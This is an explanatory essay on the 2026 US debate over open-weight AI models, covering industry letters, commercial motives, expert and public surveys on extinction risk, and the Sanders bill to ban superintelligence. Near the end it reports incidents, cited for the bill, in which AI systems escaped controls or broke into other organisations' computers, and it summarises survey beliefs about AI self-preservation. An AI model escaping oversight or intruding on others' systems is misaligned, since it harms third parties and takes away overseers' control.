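In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes a reported plan to ban Chinese open models altogether. Officials were worried about national security. They hoped to prevent a crippling cyberattack and keep America's lead, and neither report mentions extinction.

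On 24 July Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share a letter against such restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes a mainly economic case for open weights, citing wider access, lower prices and independence from any one supplier. Its signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept legal action against unlawful copying from closed models.

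The signatories concede that open weights carry risks, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models create single points of failure, and that a large community will find flaws and build safeguards, as happened with open-source software. The comparison with software is the weakest part of this argument because, as thezvi objects, the benefit of having many people look for flaws applies mostly to real open-source code. Nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights the way a programmer can by reading code, though researchers can experiment on the weights.

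The letter gives no estimate of catastrophic risk and doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. Its signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which in practice means acting after something has gone wrong, but they have not said what harm would change their minds. Alexander also expects action to come after something has gone wrong, and he has prepared himself for a ban at that point.

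OpenAI and Google initially held back but signed over the following weekend. By 3 August the number of signatories had passed 270, according to Microsoft. The official list includes Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz, EleutherAI and a few foreign companies such as France's Mistral, but not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Accounts differ on whether Musk's AI company xAI signed. The list includes SpaceX but has no separate entry for xAI, and thezvi treats the SpaceX signature as covering both.

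Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign the letter. In his statement, Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. Each side chose an example that suited its argument. The letter used cybersecurity, and Amodei used biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but defence would take years even in the best case.

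Some observers thought the companies were attacking a proposal nobody had made. Alexander could find no organisation that admitted to leading a campaign against open weights, and describes most AI safety groups as quietly neutral. But the companies had reason to worry about the government. In June, after a disagreement over a security flaw, export controls had forced Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. This also strengthened the case for open weights, since officials could not have switched off copies customers were running themselves.

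On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had signed the other letter days before. Anyone who thinks, as danielms does, that the main danger lies at the closed frontier can consistently hold both positions.

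The argument intensified again in late November, when Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Toyo Keizai Online's *オープンウエートAIは安全といえるのか､ジェンスン･フアン氏のCEO復帰を受けて論争が再燃* (2026).

### Commercial interests on both sides

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of citing safety to protect its business. The company sells access to closed models, and in July it was preparing to list its shares after investors valued it at $965 billion. Free models of similar quality would threaten its prices. Amodei replied that a ban would have shielded American laboratories from competition, but that he opposed it anyway.

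His statement is evidence against the simplest form of the accusation, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Limits on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic has accused some of them of training cheaper models on Claude's outputs. Critics think it is poorly placed to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Compulsory testing is harder to explain as self-interest, because Anthropic's models would be among the first to need it.

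Forlini is equally sceptical of the signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and it may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic work on their own chips. Replit builds its services on other companies' models, so it gains from lower prices. Its president, Michele Catasta, welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices. OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can sell. Critics quoted by thezvi mocked Microsoft and Nvidia for praising openness while keeping Windows and Nvidia's chip software closed.

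Customers also have a financial interest, which could affect the outcome more than any letter does. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, compares open models to VHS videocassettes. Many people thought the rival Betamax format was better, but JVC licensed VHS widely and VHS won. Cox thinks open models may likewise only need to be good enough, cheap and widely available.

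Commercial interest does not predict every position. Google and OpenAI depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does, but they signed the letter. The signatories asked for government policy and did not commit to publishing any model, so a signature is poor evidence that a company would release its best weights or that its leaders think doing so would be safe. Hinton suspects the companies of a different bias from the one Sacks alleges. According to Egan, Hinton said in Las Vegas that firms investing in AI have a vested interest in telling people it won't go rogue.

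## Whether risk estimates shape policy preferences

The statements of prominent people cannot show whether a high P(doom) makes someone more likely to oppose open weights. That would take a survey in which the same people give both a probability of catastrophe and their view on releasing model weights, and nobody seems to have published one. Existing surveys cover one subject or the other, so the size and direction of the correlation are unknown.

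The closest evidence is a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 American voters, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for caution about AI. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 71 per cent thought AI's potential risks were greater than its potential benefits. It also reports that 47 per cent opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23 per cent favoured it.

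These totals are compatible with almost any correlation between worrying about AI's risks and opposing open-sourcing. The share of voters who did both could be anywhere from 18 to 47 per cent. If it was 47 per cent, everyone who opposed open-sourcing was worried. If it was 18 per cent, every unworried voter opposed it, but only a quarter of the worried ones did. The voters may also have been thinking of lost jobs rather than extinction, so even their individual answers would be weak evidence of their P(doom).

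### Tool or agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreement about AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. They also said when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Although the title mentions P(doom), the published results include no probabilities of catastrophe, and they don't cover open weights.

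The answers formed two clusters of beliefs that tend to go together. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

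People in the first cluster tend to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly at 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build it. The link between preferred timing and the perceived seriousness of the risk was one of the strongest in the data.

However, a person's view on how fast AI should advance does not determine their view on releasing model weights. The LessWrong user danielms wants a law to stop frontier development but sees no urgent need to ban open-weight models. Someone who regards AI as a mere tool might still want the weights kept private because criminals could use it.

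Field's results also suggest that people's opinions of the risk don't determine what they want done about it. In the survey, 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. Engineers and researchers in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time.

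Field thinks some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. He asked people how well they knew terms such as "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans). Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

The evidence for his explanation is weak. Another term was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The correlation between knowing this term and agreeing that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read the safety literature. Fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, most of them from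 the same fellowship programme as Field, but they differed so much from everyone else that they may account for much of the pattern.

### What experts said about open release

The best figures on experts' views of openness come from a survey conducted in April and May 2023 and reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 took part. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, including that these companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can demonstrate that doing so is sufficiently safe.

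Of all respondents, 84.3 per cent agreed with that statement, including the 56.9 per cent who strongly agreed. Seven people, or 13.7 per cent, disagreed. This was one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey, which averaged 4.6 per cent per statement.

The wording made agreement easy because it put the burden of proof on the developer without specifying what would count as proof, or whether to compare the release with a closed service, a web search or the models already public. People could agree with the statement whether they thought nearly every open-weight model would pass such a test or that no powerful model ever would. Schuett and colleagues first labelled the statement "no open-sourcing" and later changed the label to "no unsafe open-sourcing" to avoid misunderstanding.

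Of the 39 people who responded to another statement, 77 per cent agreed that companies should have a system intended to track all copies of a powerful model's weights, and only one disagreed. This statement was stricter in practice than the one about open-sourcing, because no developer can track every copy of weights it has published. Fewer people objected to it, perhaps because respondents were thinking of leaks and theft.

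Schuett and colleagues selected experts with a record in the safety and governance of AGI, and about half of those who replied worked at the companies concerned. Such people probably think catastrophe more likely than most AI researchers do, but they were not asked for their estimates. Nobody can therefore tell whether the seven dissenters thought catastrophe less likely than the others did, or thought that openness would help prevent it. The survey is also dated, since it came a few weeks after GPT-4's release, when nobody had published the weights of a model that good.

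### Public opinion

Voters' views on openness are even harder to interpret. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it asked about "open sourcing" without mentioning weights, a term it expected most people not to know. Some of the 47 per cent who were opposed may have had little idea what open sourcing meant, and about 30 per cent took neither side. TIME reported that another of the institute's polls, in June 2024, also suggested voters were sceptical of open-source AI.

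In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 70 per cent agreed. If the voters in the September poll held similar views, at least 23 per cent of them agreed with the statement but did not oppose open-sourcing powerful models. Agreeing with the statement commits people to very little, and to no position on releasing model weights.

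Polls from 2026 deal mostly with testing, bans and the speed of development. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 per cent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and that 80 per cent would let the federal government block a risky one. Such a rule could stop a developer from publishing weights, but the poll doesn't show whether people would want stricter rules for open-weight models than for closed ones.

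Support for a policy depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a June survey that asked 1,007 voters to choose between pairs of policies. In the survey, 63 per cent preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred a ban to mandatory safety standards. Public fear of AI can hardly have varied that much within one survey. A poll on open weights that offered only free release or prohibition would probably exaggerate support for both, since many people might prefer compulsory tests or access for vetted researchers.

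People also weigh the danger against other things they care about. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September found that most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States needs it to compete and must develop it faster than China. Those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other possible effects. Many people's opinions on particular dangers could therefore follow from a general attitude to AI.

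### Attempts to change people's minds

An experiment can sometimes show whether one opinion causes another. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages, then asked about their beliefs again. One passage, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, summarised the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, and a third from an essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of several technologies. The fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction.

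Concern about catastrophe rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews are hard to shift. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage.

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 changed its views more. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, followed by a discussion in which the host raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The share who strongly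 agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. If newcomers' policy views change as easily as their estimates, a single persuasive talk or headline could create a correlation between the two.

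The study had no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Soares was also one of the study's two authors. Even if the change was genuine, the talk affected both answers, so the study cannot show that higher estimates made people give the risk a higher priority. The study also included no question about open weights.

### Why estimates and preferences might go together

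If a good survey found that people with a high P(doom) were more likely to oppose open weights, the correlation would have at least four plausible explanations.

If people base their preferences on their risk estimates, the effect of a higher estimate depends on whether they think release raises or lowers the risk. Forecasters A and C, from the invented example, both put the risk of losing control of AI at 18 per cent, but A thinks release would cut that risk by a tenth and C thinks it would raise it by a tenth. If new evidence persuaded both of them that the risk was 36 per cent, the change each expects from release would grow from 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points, giving A more reason to favour release and C more reason to oppose it. In a population with equal numbers of As and Cs, the average view of release might not change, even though everyone's view followed from their estimate. A survey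 therefore needs to ask people both how large they think the risk is and how they think release would affect it.

People's general view of AI could instead shape both their risk estimates and their positions on open weights. Suppose 100 people see AI as an agent and 100 see it as a tool. In the first group, 80 put P(doom) at 10 per cent or more and 70 oppose open weights. In the second, 20 give an estimate that high and 30 oppose open weights. Within each group, people with high and low estimates are equally likely to oppose release. Across all 200, however, 62 per cent of those with high estimates oppose it, compared with 38 per cent of those with low estimates. Someone who saw only the combined figures would probably conclude that fear of extinction turns people against open models, although the estimates in this example have no effect.

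People may also choose their estimates to suit their preferences. Those who love open-source software have a reason to find stories of rogue AI far-fetched, and those who already distrust powerful technology have a reason to believe them. Estimates of extinction risk are easy to adjust because nobody can check them in time to hold the forecaster accountable.

Finally, people may take both opinions from their colleagues, employer or political party. In Field's survey, industry respondents thought the risks more overstated than safety researchers did, which fits this explanation. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, however, company staff agreed with the proposed safety practices more than academics or people from civil society did, even though those practices would have restricted their employers. The groups were too small to show a reliable difference on any single practice, including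 the one on open-sourcing.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | If an experiment changed only a person's estimate | Among people with the same worldview | If a person changed employer or party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates cause preferences | Their view on weights would change, in a direction that depends on what they think release does | Estimates would still predict views on weights | Nothing would change unless their estimate did |
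| A worldview causes both | Their view on weights would stay the same | Estimates would not predict views on weights | Nothing would change unless their worldview did |
| People fit estimates to preferences | Their view on weights would stay the same | Estimates would still predict views on weights | Their estimate would change only after their view on weights did |
| Group loyalty or employment drives both | Their view on weights would stay the same | Estimates would predict views mainly because members of a group agree | Both would tend to move towards the new group's views |

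More than one explanation could be right, and a person could move from one kind of reasoning to another. The little direct evidence comes from individuals. Scott Alexander dropped his early objection to openness because he came to see how much computing power matters, and Hinton stopped calling for a ban because he thought the fight was lost. Neither attributes his change of position to a lower P(doom). People can be wrong about their own reasons, but these cases at least show that a preference can change while the estimate stays high.

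Some writers on openness also separate the question of how likely a catastrophe is from the question of how open-sourcing would affect that risk. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) argues that existential risk takes up a disproportionate share of public debate, and says nobody can prove or disprove that AI might directly cause human extinction. It then considers how open-sourcing would affect the risk under different conditions, a question people can ask whatever their P(doom).

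A fairly cheap experiment could test the first explanation. The format of a question can change people's estimates a great deal, for example when they see the odds of other rare events before answering. Researchers could randomly assign participants to different question formats, then ask all of them whether model weights should be released. If the groups gave very different probabilities but the same views on release, the probabilities people state would appear to have little influence on the policy they prefer. This result would not be decisive, because a format may change the number a person writes down without changing how worried they are.

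Asking about particular dangers would also help. The study *Why They're Worried* (2023) asked experts who had signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development whether unintentionally misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use. The answer should predict someone's view on releasing weights better than a single P(doom) does, because release affects misuse more directly than it affects what happens inside a closed laboratory.

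### The reaction of September 2026

In September 2026 AI researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction reached millions of people. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

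Similar figures had been in print for years. Axios suggests that they alarmed people because the public interprets them differently from researchers. Researchers may use 10 per cent to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The comparison explains the alarm better than it justifies a policy, because a passenger can avoid the risk by staying at home, while a government has to consider how much each available measure would reduce it.

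Senator Bernie Sanders announced the most drastic AI bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September, a few days before this panic, so the panic could not have prompted it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or broken into other organisations' computers. These concrete incidents seem to have influenced the bill's origin more than any probability estimate did.

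The panic may have helped the bill find supporters. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the full text on 23 September, several employees of AI companies endorsed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes one of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. His very high estimate of the risk matches his policy preference, but that preference concerns building superintelligence, and the article does not report his view on open weights.

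Public opinion after the panic is hard to compare with opinion before it, because pollsters asked different questions. The CBS News survey about a week later found widespread worry but little support for stopping AI. Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, from the run-up to the November elections, reports that 64 per cent thought development was too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Most people in both parties thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so they differed more over the pace than over the goal. Party loyalty could explain part of that difference, since President Trump opposed a slowdown, but Republicans also gave more weight to competing with China, which could explain part of it too.

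The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had rules in place. Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar does not mention weights or open release, but the bill would still affect open-weight models, in some ways more than closed ones.

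The summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can "easily be modified" to match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Since anyone can modify a published model, one just below the limit might be legal to offer as a service but illegal to release for download. The limit may also be lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because a system that only matched human performance would reach it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. If he was right, and open-weight models stay only months behind, the bill could soon apply to them too.

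The ban would be harder to enforce for open weights. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but it could not recall published copies, so it would have to act before release. It could do so under the approval requirement if the law treated publishing weights as deployment, which is unclear from the summary. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for violating the ban. Because the ban forbids any person to deploy such a system, it might apply to someone who only ran a downloaded copy.

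Sanders also objects to leaving humanity's future to a few technology executives. A similar fear leads Buterin to argue for open models that people can run themselves, while Sanders wants a federal department to decide what anyone may build. The bill's supporters may therefore include people who want the weights of less capable models published.
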